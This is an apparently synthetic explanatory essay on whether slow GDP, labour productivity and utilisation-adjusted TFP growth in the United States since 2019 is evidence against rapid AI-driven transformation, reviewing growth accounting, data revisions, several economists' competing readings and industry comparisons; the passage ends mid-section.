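# Slow GDP and productivity growth as evidence against rapid technology-driven transformation

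## What GDP and productivity measure, and what sceptics infer from them

Economists often judge a new technology by its effect on national output. If a technology lets businesses make more with the workers and equipment they already have, output should grow faster than labour and capital do, and the difference should appear in official statistics. Sceptics of rapid technological change observe that output per hour, or output per unit of all inputs, is still growing slowly, and infer that the technology is having less effect than its promoters believe. Most of the current debate concerns artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States, though economists had much the same argument about the computer. The argument relies on a few statistics, and what anyone can infer from them depends a good deal on exactly how they are defined.

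### Real GDP and labour productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting. A loaf of bread enters the total, for example, but the flour the baker bought is not added separately. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American figures, also describes GDP in its *Glossary* as a sum of spending: household consumption, private investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports.

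Spending goes up when prices go up, even if nobody produces anything more. Statisticians therefore divide spending by a price index, called a deflator, to obtain real GDP. If spending on a country's output rises by 5 percent and the deflator rises by 3 percent, real GDP has grown by about 2 percent. If the deflator is too high, real GDP will be too low, and vice versa. The RAND economist Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, gives the example of a smartphone with features that no earlier phone had. If statisticians treat its higher price purely as inflation, they overstate inflation and understate real output growth.

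Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* counts paid travel between job sites, coffee breaks and machine downtime as hours worked, but not paid holidays. The Bureau's main productivity figures cover the business sector rather than all of GDP. They exclude general government, households and nonprofits that serve households, because statisticians estimate the output of those sectors mainly from employees' pay. Output estimated this way would show little or no productivity growth even if a technology made government departments twice as efficient.

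Output per hour rises when the economy produces more in the same hours, or the same amount in fewer hours. This can happen simply because workers have more equipment. A labourer with an excavator moves more earth than one with a shovel, even if the excavator is not a new invention. Economists call growth in the capital available per hour worked "capital deepening". They need a second measure to find out how much of the growth in output per hour goes beyond capital deepening.

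### Growth accounting and the residual

Total factor productivity (TFP) is that measure. It is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, which is why economists also call it the residual. Nobody observes it directly. The method for calculating it, growth accounting, goes back to a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow, and in its simplest form it is one line of arithmetic:

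TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth)

The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the rest. The formula uses these shares as weights because it assumes that competition makes each input earn what it adds to production. Under that assumption, if capital earns 35 percent of income, 1 percent more capital should yield about 0.35 percent more output. The formula also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output.

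In a hypothetical economy, output grows by 2.5 percent in a year, hours by 0.3 percent and capital by 4.5 percent, and capital's share of income is 0.35.

| | Growth (percent) | Share | Contribution to output growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 4.5 | 0.35 | 1.58 |
| Hours worked | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| TFP (the remainder) | | | 0.73 |
| Output | 2.5 | | 2.5 |

Labour productivity grows by 2.2 percent (output growth of 2.5 percent minus 0.3 percent growth in hours worked), while total factor productivity (TFP) grows by only about 0.7 percent. The difference of about 1.5 percentage points comes from capital deepening. It equals the 4.2 percent growth in capital per hour multiplied by capital's share of income, 0.35. About two thirds of the growth in output per hour therefore comes from giving workers more equipment. An optimist could quote 2.2 percent and a sceptic 0.7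 percent for the same economy in the same year.

When measuring labour input, the Bureau of Labor Statistics weights hours by workers' age, sex, education and employment status, because an hour of a surgeon's work is not equivalent to an hour of a cashier's. These weights matter most when the mix of workers changes quickly. In recessions, for example, less skilled workers tend to lose their jobs first, which raises the average skill of those still employed. Measuring labour in raw hours would wrongly count this as a gain in TFP.

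Another correction accounts for how intensively firms use their inputs. A factory that adds a night shift gets more out of the same machines, and staff under pressure get more done in an hour. Both raise TFP as the simple formula calculates it, though neither is a technological advance. Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, describes the series that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes to remove this effect. Statisticians cannot observe effort or the hours that machines run, but they can observe hours per worker. Fernald assumes that a firm in need of more output will lengthen the working week, push staff harder and run equipment for longer, all at the same time. He therefore uses changes in hours per worker as a proxy for changes in the other two, and estimates separately for each industry how closely they move together.

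Suppose that one percentage point of the invented economy's 2.5 percent output growth came from working existing staff and equipment harder. Utilisation-adjusted TFP growth is then 0.73 minus 1, or about −0.3 percent. The measure that many economists regard as closest to technological progress has fallen, even though output grew at a respectable rate and output per hour rose by 2.2 percent.

### What negative TFP growth means

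A negative TFP figure rarely means that a country has become worse at making things, though some writers read TFP directly as a measure of progress. Eli Dourado, in *Total Factor Productivity*, a web page that charts the San Francisco series, explains that TFP rises as technology and institutions improve and falls as they deteriorate. On that reading, a figure of −0.3 percent would indicate a slight deterioration. American firms did not become less capable between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, yet utilisation-adjusted TFP went from growing at an annual rate of 2.35 percent to falling at an annual rate of 2.19 percent, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page.

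Idle capacity is one common cause of a fall in measured TFP. When orders fall, a car plant may drop a shift but keep all its robots. Growth accounts generally assume that capital services are proportional to the capital stock, so output falls while recorded capital input does not, and measured TFP falls as a result. Keeping skilled staff on the payroll through a slump, because the firm expects to need them later, has the same effect. The utilisation adjustment is meant to remove these swings, but it works only to the extent that hours per worker track how intensively firms use their staff and equipment. Hours are probably a poor guide to how much of a data centre is in use, because few people work there.

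Investment that has not yet raised output can also lower TFP growth. If capital in the invented economy had grown by 6.5 percent instead of 4.5, because firms were installing equipment that they had not yet learned to use, the contribution of capital would rise by 0.7 points. With output unchanged, TFP growth before any adjustment for utilisation would fall from 0.73 percent to almost zero. The residual would be the same whether the investment later led to much faster growth or turned out to be wasted.

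National TFP also falls through misallocation, when workers and capital move from firms that use them well to firms that use them badly, even if no firm becomes less efficient. Fernald notes that the quarterly series does not correct for such reallocation, or for departures from perfect competition, because the necessary industry data arrive too late.

Finally, the residual collects the errors in every other term. Understating output growth by half a point understates TFP growth by the same amount. Capital is especially hard to measure because firms mostly own the equipment they use, so no market sets a rent for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has to calculate the rent using estimates of how long each type of asset lasts. The Bureau also cautions that TFP growth can reflect better management and economies of scale as well as new technology, so positive TFP growth needs to be interpreted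 as carefully as negative growth.

### The sceptical argument

The technologies at issue are usually candidates for the title of general purpose technology: one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity and the computer did. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, judge that AI appears to have all of these characteristics. Sytsma is less sure, because use of AI is heavy in information and professional services and limited across much of the rest of the economy. The label matters because a general purpose technology should raise productivity nearly everywhere for many years, and an effect on that scale ought to be visible in national figures. A sceptic can then argue as follows:

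1. A technology that is transforming an economy lets businesses produce much more from given amounts of labour and capital.
2. Gains of that size would raise the growth of measured labour productivity or TFP within the period under study.
3. Measured growth has not risen much in that period, or it has risen for reasons unrelated to the technology.
4. Therefore the technology has not been transforming the economy in that period.

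The logic is sound, so any dispute must be about the premises. One weakness is that "much more" has no agreed size. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that generative AI will raise global GDP by 7 percent over a decade, and a McKinsey estimate that annual growth could increase by 3 to 4 percentage points. Spread evenly, 7 percent over ten years is about 0.7 points a year. Ordinary fluctuations in the figures could easily hide an increase of that size, but not an extra 3 points a year. Slow growth is therefore much stronger evidence against the McKinsey scenario having begun than against the Goldman Sachs one.

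Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, sets out a full version of the argument in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. American labour productivity has grown faster since 2022 than it did before the pandemic, but Luck argues that this is because growth in hours worked has slowed, while output growth has hardly changed. Luck attributes the slowdown in hours to firms shedding workers whom they had kept on through 2020 and 2021, and finds that the industries that use AI most do not account for the change. This version of the argument is therefore only as strong as its alternative explanation for the rise in productivity growth. Luck concludes only that the data do not yet support a technology-driven boom as the working assumption.

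In 1987 the growth economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, but this faded after about 2004, and Robert Gordon of Northwestern University became the leading advocate of the view that digital inventions matter less than electricity, the combustion engine and indoor plumbing did. AI then revived Solow's puzzle. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox* contrasted rapid progress in image recognition with a decade in which measured productivity growth had halved. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, updating Solow's line: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data."

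### Three different conclusions

Sceptics draw different conclusions from slow GDP and productivity growth. Some conclude that businesses are adopting the technology slowly, and others that it has small effects even where businesses have adopted it. Others predict that it will not transform the economy soon. A person can hold any one of these views and reject the other two, so each needs its own evidence.

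Productivity figures are poor evidence on the speed of adoption, because surveys can measure it directly. The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* reported that use of AI at work was slipping, based on a Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly among both consumers and firms, although most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. In the early years of a technology, adoption can easily grow rapidly while intensive use remains low.

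A national figure also cannot show by itself whether the effects are small where firms do use the technology. Acemoglu explains why with Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in aggregate TFP from automation equals the share of tasks automated multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. A technology that cuts costs by 20 percent in 5 percent of the economy adds 1 percent to TFP, as does one that cuts costs by 5 percent in 20 percent of the economy. Someone who sees only the 1 percent cannot tell whether the technology is powerful but little used or weak but widely used, and the prospects in the two cases are very different. To find out which it is, researchers have to look at the firms and workers who use the technology.

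The forecast that gains from AI will disappoint goes furthest beyond the data. Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute makes it in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), after citing a San Francisco Fed measure that had grown by just 0.2 percent over the year. (Frey calls the measure labour productivity, but the series that the bank adjusts for utilisation is total factor productivity, or TFP.) That figure gives the forecast little support. The forecast depends instead on Frey's claim that people must check what AI produces, which takes scarce expertise and uses up much of the time saved. Productivity growth could then stay low even as adoption spreads. But if the claim is wrong, or if checking becomes quicker or needs less expertise, one year of weak TFP growth is very weak evidence about the next ten.

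Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had only small effects on aggregate productivity so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, which is close to Luck's view of the facts to date. Yet they think AI will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity, so their forecast is only loosely connected to the past record. Dourado's position is further from theirs and hardly depends on current statistics. According to the summary in the forum post *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, better media output can do little for aggregate productivity because media make up perhaps 2 percent of global GDP, and stagnation will continue however good AI models become unless bigger industries change.

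### Three ways to resist the argument

Those who believe a transformation is under way can dispute that measured productivity growth has stayed slow by pointing to US output per hour, which has grown faster since 2019 than in the 2010s. Sceptics usually respond by citing utilisation-adjusted TFP instead of labour productivity, because it looks much weaker. The two sides then disagree partly about which measure should count and partly about causes, since faster growth that coincides with a new technology may have come from something else.

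Another answer is that the gains are real but will arrive after the period the sceptic has examined, because businesses need years to reorganise around a new technology. The economist Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, argues that the most transformative inventions have rarely delivered on schedule. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that labour productivity pulled ahead of TFP in the mid-1990s, before the computer boom was clear in the data, much as it has recently. People who give this answer often agree with the sceptic that adoption is slow, and disagree only about what will follow. But the figures can be equally disappointing for years whether or not a technology has a great future, so people who give this answer need some way to tell the two cases apart in the meantime.

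The remaining answer is that official figures, even if correctly calculated, do not capture what the technology contributes. Free services add little to GDP however much people value them, and deflators may miss improvements in quality. Firms also spend heavily on training and redesigning their work, and national accounts treat much of that spending as a running cost rather than investment. This last point overlaps with the claim of delay. The International Productivity Monitor (2026) describes a productivity J-curve, in which official statistics understate TFP early on, when this unrecorded investment is booming.

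Arguing that GDP leaves out important benefits can also concede most of what the sceptic claims. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* describes a hypothetical drug that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health, made in automated factories that run on cheap fusion power, and argues that it would account for almost none of global GDP because it would cost so little to make. Anyone who finds that persuasive has a reason to distrust slow growth as evidence against transformation, but also a reason to expect growth to stay slow.

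## What the United States figures since 2019 show

The sceptical argument holds only if measured growth has stayed slow while the technology spread. Whether it has in the United States depends on the measure. Real GDP has grown at an ordinary pace since 2024 and labour productivity has grown faster than it did in the 2010s, but utilisation-adjusted TFP has barely grown over the most recent year or so of data.

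### Real GDP since 2024

Real GDP grew by 2.8 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025, according to the March 2026 version of *Real Gross Domestic Product*, the official annual series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes on FRED. In the first three quarters of 2026, it grew at annual rates of 2.5, 2.2 and 4.3 percent. The third-quarter figure comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so output rose by about 1.1 percent during the third quarter.

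Spending on AI contributed a good deal to the strong third quarter. Brown (2026) reports in the Axios article *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that the Bureau raised its first estimate because of business investment linked to the AI buildout, investment in software, and consumer spending. But a new data centre adds to demand even if nobody becomes more productive by using it. Federal Reserve staff (2026) drew this distinction in a July note on how to monitor whether AI's effects remain concentrated in investment or start to appear in the labour market and aggregate productivity. They saw limited signs of a broad transformation in the output and labour data, although financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI.

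The GDP figures also change considerably after their first publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes three estimates for each quarter over about two months, then revises several years of data every September. The table gives its successive estimates of annualised growth, most of which appear in its *GDP Price Index* (2026).

| Quarter | First estimate | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
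| Q4 2025 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Q3 2026 | 3.4 | 4.3 | – | 4.3 |

Estimated growth for the last quarter of 2025 has fallen from a modest rate in February 2026 to almost none in the latest figure, which comes from Brown's chart. Estimates for the first half of 2026 have risen. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*, the September 2026 update covered every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026. Many of the analyses that economists published in the spring and summer therefore rest on figures the Bureau has since replaced.

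Growth in the United Kingdom has been slower. British GDP grew by 1.2 percent in 2025, then by 0.6 and 0.5 percent in the first two quarters of 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics' *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026). These quarterly figures are not annualised, as American ones are; at annual rates they would be about 2.4 and 2.0 percent. Over the six quarters from the end of 2024, British GDP rose by 2.0 percent, or about 1.3 percent a year. Labour productivity can have grown faster than GDP only if total hours worked fell. The comparison with the United States is useful because British firms can buy much the same AI services as American ones, but it is weak because the two economies differ in so many other ways.

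### Labour productivity and its revisions

The newest American productivity figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated 8 December. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Output grew at the same rate and hours did not change. The Bureau's first estimate, about a month earlier, was 3.6 percent. Nearly all of the revision came from output growth, which the Bureau raised by 1.2 percentage points after receiving new GDP figures.

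A revision of 1.3 points is almost as large as the average growth rate of the 2010s, but without annualising it is only about 0.3 points. The Bureau first estimated that output per hour rose by 0.9 percent between the second and third quarters, and now estimates about 1.2 percent. The revision also raised estimated growth since the third quarter of 2025 from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. It raised average annual growth since late 2019 by only about 0.05 points, because the 0.3 percent is spread over nearly seven years.

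The first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, a year earlier, was also 4.9 percent. The Productivity Institute, a British research body, said it suggested an improving trend but warned that "one quarter does not a trend make." By March 2026 the figure had been revised up to 5.2 percent, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*. Later revisions must have lowered it, since the Bureau now describes 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026 as the highest rate since the third quarter of 2020.

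Growth was much weaker in the next three quarters. The Bureau first announced 2.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025, then cut this to 1.8, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). It cut its figure for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 percent (Quartz, 2026), and its first figure for the second quarter was 1.4 percent. The latest data imply that productivity grew at an average annual rate of about 1.6 percent over those three quarters, so the 2.4 percent over the year depends heavily on the strong quarter before them. If the Bureau lowers that quarter's figure again, the annual figure will also fall.

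The longer comparison is much more reliable. From the fourth quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, labour productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year, as output grew by 2.7 percent and hours by 0.4 percent. In the previous business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019, it grew by 1.5 percent a year. Over almost seven years, the faster growth left output per hour about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. An average growth rate depends only on the levels at the start and the end, so the whole difference would disappear only if the latest level were about 5 percent too high, an error larger than any ordinary revision.

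Growth of 2.3 percent is well above the rate of the 2010s, but it almost equals the average of 2.2 percent since 1947 and is below the rate of nearly 3 percent during the computer boom from 1995 to 2004. Some economists doubt that growth has accelerated much. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, calculated in August that output per hour had risen by about 2 percent over the year to the second quarter, only slightly above the trend from 2004 to 2019. That trend starts before the weakest years and includes the end of the computer boom, so it is a higher baseline than the Bureau's 2007–2019 cycle. Klein was also writing before the September revisions and the strong third quarter.

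Productivity growth also varies by sector. Productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0 percent over the latest year, twice the rate for nonfarm business. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the same year and has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since late 2019. A general purpose technology should eventually help factories too, so a sceptic can fairly cite manufacturing as a large part of the economy where little has changed. But manufacturing productivity was growing even more slowly before 2019, so its weak growth since then is little evidence about AI in particular.

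### How Fernald's series adjusts for utilisation

Sceptics rely on John Fernald's series for the San Francisco Fed more than on any other statistic. As the previous section explained, it uses working hours as a guide to how hard firms are using their staff and equipment. The calculation has four main steps:

1. Start with ordinary TFP growth in the business sector.
2. For each industry, measure how far the average working week has lengthened or shortened relative to its long-run trend. Removing the trend matters because a gradual move towards part-time work would otherwise look like growing slack.
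3. Multiply that change by a coefficient for the industry, which captures how much effort and the running time of machines have usually changed along with the working week. Economists estimate these coefficients from swings in demand that have little to do with technology, such as changes in military spending, because a new technology could itself alter working hours.
4. Add up the results, giving larger industries more weight, and subtract the total from ordinary TFP growth.

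The invented economy in the previous section had TFP growth of 0.73 percent, and the adjusted figure was one point lower because staff and equipment were working harder. For example, suppose the working week lengthens by 1 percent relative to trend everywhere. Manufacturing makes up a quarter of the economy and has a coefficient of 1.6, so it contributes 0.25 × 1.6 × 1, or 0.4 points. Services make up the rest and have a coefficient of 0.8, so they contribute 0.6 points. The total adjustment is 1 point, so adjusted TFP falls by about 0.3 percent.

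A small change in the working week can therefore change the result a lot. If the true coefficients were half as large, perhaps because firms now respond to demand in other ways, the adjustment would be half a percentage point and TFP would have grown by 0.2 percent. This sensitivity is one reason to treat small differences in the adjusted series with caution.

Luck reported for CSIS that utilisation-adjusted TFP grew by 0.07 percent in the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent. A sharp fall in the second quarter then lowered the level of TFP by about half a percent. TFP growth will probably be much higher in the third quarter, at least before adjusting for utilisation, because output grew quickly while hours were flat. In *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted*, Poleg smooths the volatile quarterly changes into five-year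 averages and sees no sustained acceleration in the AI era. A five-year average to mid-2026 still includes more than a year from before ChatGPT's launch, so it would be slow to show a recent change.

The gap of about 2.4 points between the two measures has to come from more capital per hour worked, better-qualified workers or more intensive use of existing staff and equipment. If it all came from capital, and capital's share of income were 35 percent, capital per hour would have had to grow by about 7 percent in a single year. That is very fast even in an investment boom, so more intensive use probably explains part of the gap. If so, some of the recent gain in labour productivity may be temporary.

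### Luck's case that slower growth in hours explains the pickup

In Luck's comparison, labour productivity growth rose from about 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to about 2.4 percent since 2022. Output growth barely changed between the two periods, but annual growth in labour input, measured through 2025, slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. Luck finds that this slowdown can account for the whole measured pickup in total factor productivity (TFP), which leaves a slightly negative residual for technology.

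In ordinary growth accounting, slower growth in labour with unchanged output growth raises TFP growth. With a labour share of 0.65, a labour slowdown of 1.3 points adds about 0.85 points, so Luck's accounts include a pickup in TFP growth. The residual turns negative only because Luck attributes that pickup to firms shedding surplus pandemic staff, so it does not show that TFP fell. The accounts cannot confirm the attribution, because a technology that let firms produce the same amount with fewer people would produce the same figures.

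Luck also prefers the staffing explanation because of comparisons between industries and because growth in capital input slowed too. That slowdown is hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labour-saving technology unless the accounts miss a great deal of intangible capital. The adjusted TFP series, which uses different data, also seems to support the staffing explanation. But Fernald's adjustment is meant, in principle, to detect underused staff kept on the payroll, among other things, so the two pieces of evidence partly measure the same thing and their agreement is less impressive.

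The starting date is a bigger problem for Luck. If a firm keeps idle staff in 2021 and lets them go in 2023, its output per hour first falls and then recovers, so growth looks fast when measured from 2022. If the comparison starts at the end of 2019, before the pandemic, the fall and the recovery should roughly cancel out. Yet productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since then, almost the same as Luck's rate since 2022. Shedding surplus staff can explain growth over the whole period only if firms already had too many workers in late 2019, or if they now operate with unusually few.

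Luck also compares the current figures with earlier episodes and thinks they look like 2009. After the recessions of 2001 and 2009, productivity jumped because firms cut labour faster than output fell. Between 1995 and 2000, by contrast, productivity accelerated while output grew by about 5 percent a year, well above its norm of 3 percent. The current figures also do not resemble those from 1987 to 1995, the quiet early years of the personal computer, when output grew by about 3 percent a year, productivity grew by 1.5 percent, and hours were still rising. Luck describes hours today as falling, but in the newest official figures they are roughly flat, up 0.2 percent over the year.

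The comparison with the 1990s is right about output. Even with the strong third quarter, output in the nonfarm business sector grew by only 2.6 percent over the latest year. But output growth is roughly the sum of productivity growth and growth in hours worked, and hours grew much faster in the late 1990s. If productivity grew by about 3 percent a year then, hours must have grown by about 2 percent, compared with 0.4 percent a year since 2019. For output to grow by 5 percent now, productivity would have to grow by more than 4.5 percent, far faster than during the computer boom. Requiring output to accelerate as it did then therefore holds AI to a much higher standard than computers had to meet.

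The resemblance to 2009 is also incomplete, because firms cut staff that year in response to a collapse in sales. In the third quarter of 2026, by contrast, consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Slow growth in hours alongside strong demand could mean that firms need fewer workers or cannot find more. In either case, the productivity gains could last longer than those that follow a recession.

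Whether the faster productivity growth lasts has large consequences for the federal budget. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares official budget forecasts, added an allowance for AI to its productivity assumptions in February 2026. Luck estimates that the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over a decade if the part of the acceleration due to slower growth in labour fully reversed. If the staffing explanation is right, productivity growth should slow once firms have the workforce they want. Each further year of growth above 2 percent makes that explanation less plausible, but does not show that AI is the cause.

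### Mihov's and Frey's readings

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, goes further than Luck. The journalist 冯 (2026) interviewed Mihov in July for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Mihov had recalculated the figures for 2024 and 2025 and found that labour productivity growth did not come from TFP. Mihov considered 2026 worse because labour productivity had slowed and TFP growth had turned negative, which Mihov described as the same workers producing less with the same equipment.

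When the interview appeared, official GDP and productivity figures for 2026 covered only the first quarter, when productivity growth was 0.3 percent. A rate that low implies negative TFP growth if capital per hour was rising at a roughly normal pace. The San Francisco Fed's figure for the second quarter also supports Mihov. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis has since raised its estimate of first-quarter GDP growth from 2.1 to 2.5 percent, and the third quarter was the strongest for labour productivity in six years. Any claim about 2026 as a whole now needs to be recalculated.

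Frey's article for Social Europe compares growth of 0.2 percent in the San Francisco series, which it mislabels as labour productivity, with headline labour productivity growth of 1.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. The 0.2 percent is growth over a year, but the 1.8 percent is an annualised rate for one quarter. Labour productivity grew by 2.5 percent over the year to that quarter, on the estimates available in the spring, so the gap between the two measures was wider than Frey's comparison suggests. The mislabelling could also lead readers to conclude wrongly that labour productivity growth had nearly stopped.

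### The San Francisco Fed's comparison with the 1990s

Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, economists at the San Francisco Fed, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same series. Their Economic Letter of May 2026 uses a regime-switching model, which assumes that the economy alternates between long periods of high and low average productivity growth. Because nobody can directly observe which kind of period the economy is in, the model estimates the probability of each from the growth rates, allowing for a lot of random variation from quarter to quarter.

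Suppose that productivity grows by an average of 3 percent in a high-growth period and 1.5 percent in a low-growth one, and that quarterly rates typically fall within 3 points of the average. These figures are invented, but they show how slowly the evidence builds up. If the two kinds of period seem equally likely at first, a quarter with growth of 4.9 percent raises the probability of high growth from 50 to about 61 percent, and a quarter with growth of 3.6 percent raises it to about 56 percent. On either estimate, one very good quarter changes the probability only a little, and several weak quarters would undo the change.

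With data to the end of 2025, the San Francisco Fed model gives a 57 percent probability of a high-growth period when it uses labour productivity and 21 percent when it uses utilisation-adjusted TFP. Abdelrahman and Foerster consider neither result strong enough to establish that a high-growth period has begun. They suggest that labour productivity shows stronger signs of high growth because firms have invested heavily in AI, which gives workers better tools, while the broader efficiency gains that would raise TFP have yet to appear.

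They then test what the model would have shown during the computer boom. With all the data now available, it clearly identifies the late 1990s as a high-growth period, but that is partly hindsight, because its estimates for earlier years also use data from later ones. When they cut off the data at 1997, both probabilities were rising, and the one based on labour productivity was higher, but it was not certain that a boom had started. The situation was even less clear to economists at the time, because this test uses revised data that nobody had in 1997.

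The test is good evidence that mixed signals can occur early in a boom, but much weaker evidence that a boom is coming, because it covers a single episode that the economists chose knowing how it turned out. Estimating how often labour productivity pulls ahead of TFP before a lasting acceleration would also require the cases in which it pulled ahead and then fell back. The model also doesn't separate the causes of growth, so a probability of 57 percent refers to fast growth from any source.

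### Why economists disagree about TFP

Chad Syverson, a productivity economist at the University of Chicago, sees a more general pickup. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, he calculates that labour productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with about 1.5 percent in the 2010s, and says the same patterns hold for TFP. The TFP claim seems to contradict the San Francisco series, though he does not name the data behind it.

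Much of the disagreement probably comes from the adjustment for utilisation. Luck's accounts also contain a pickup in TFP before any adjustment, so Luck and Syverson may agree on the measured figures and differ over how much of the rise reflects lasting efficiency. They also cover different periods, since Syverson compares four years with a decade, whereas the figure of 0.07 percent is for a single year. Abdelrahman and Foerster describe growth in adjusted TFP over the whole period since 2022 as relatively modest, which is still higher than near zero.

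Analysts who give capital different weights will also get different TFP growth rates from the same data. The labour share of output in the nonfarm business sector fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Capital's share rises as labour's falls, so when capital is growing faster than hours, growth accounts attribute more of the growth to capital and less to TFP. In the invented economy from the previous section, raising capital's share from 0.35 to 0.47 would cut TFP growth from 0.73 to about 0.2 percent, with no change in output, hours or equipment. If capital's share has risen because firms charge higher margins, rather than because their equipment adds more to production, the larger weight understates TFP growth.

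Luck finds that capital input grew more slowly than before the pandemic, while Abdelrahman and Foerster attribute the gains in labour productivity to workers having more and better equipment. Both can be right, because capital deepening depends on capital per hour worked. If growth in capital slowed by 0.3 percentage points and growth in hours by 1.3, capital per hour would grow 1 point faster than before, which would add about 0.35 points to labour productivity growth. Some of the capital deepening since 2022 may therefore come from slow growth in hours, in addition to any effect of the AI investment boom.

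### When the pickup began

Even if productivity growth has risen for good, generative AI can have started the rise only if it was in use when the rise began. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve Board economists, think the pickup mostly came too early for generative AI to have started it. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, before the September revisions and the strong third quarter, but neither changes whether the pickup or the technology came first.

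Syverson also doubts that AI was the only initial cause, because the acceleration began while investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. Syverson points out that Americans changed jobs and started businesses at higher rates during the recovery from the pandemic, which fits the timing of the acceleration better. New firms and better matches between workers and jobs could both raise productivity without any new technology.

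Later growth is harder to attribute. The effects of pandemic-era job changes might have faded by 2025 just as those of AI were growing, in which case the national average would have looked steady throughout. Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts, since AI investment and business use have both grown quickly. By the same reasoning, the early start of the pickup is weaker evidence against AI's role in 2026 than in 2023.

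Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Output per hour is about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the pace of the previous cycle, so on Furman's estimate AI accounts for roughly a tenth of the improvement. He nevertheless expects labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year, though he dismisses the 10 percent growth that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. The current rate of 2.3 percent is already close to his forecast, mostly for reasons other than AI, by his estimate.

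## Whether industries and firms that use more AI have become more productive

National productivity figures combine any effect of AI with the recovery from the pandemic, changes in immigration and other changes since 2019. Comparing industries can separate some of these influences. Firms in information, finance and professional services use AI most, while those in mining, construction, hotels and restaurants use it least. If AI had driven the rise in national productivity growth, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most.

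### What a comparison of industries can detect

Economists test this by measuring how much each industry uses AI and how much its productivity growth has changed, then checking whether the two are correlated. Anything that affects growth equally in all industries does not affect the comparison, which is its main advantage over national figures. For the same reason, the comparison would not detect a gain from AI that every industry shared equally.

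To judge AI's effect on an industry, the change in its productivity growth matters more than the growth rate. Output per hour in software was rising quickly long before ChatGPT, so fast growth there now is weak evidence about AI.

Industry figures are also noisy, which makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose that AI added 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the half of industries that use it most, and nothing in the rest. Suppose also that, for unrelated reasons, an industry's change in growth typically differs from the average by about 2 points. With 20 industries, the estimated gap between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 1.9 points, too large to distinguish the 0.5-point effect from chance. With 60 industries, the margin would still be about 1 point. These numbers are invented, but they show why finding no relationship is much better evidence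 against a large effect than against a modest one.

### Luck's regressions

The most sceptical results come from Luck's article for CSIS. Luck compared industries on six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. None of the six predicts in which industries growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022, or where productivity accelerated through 2024, the latest year with published detail by industry.

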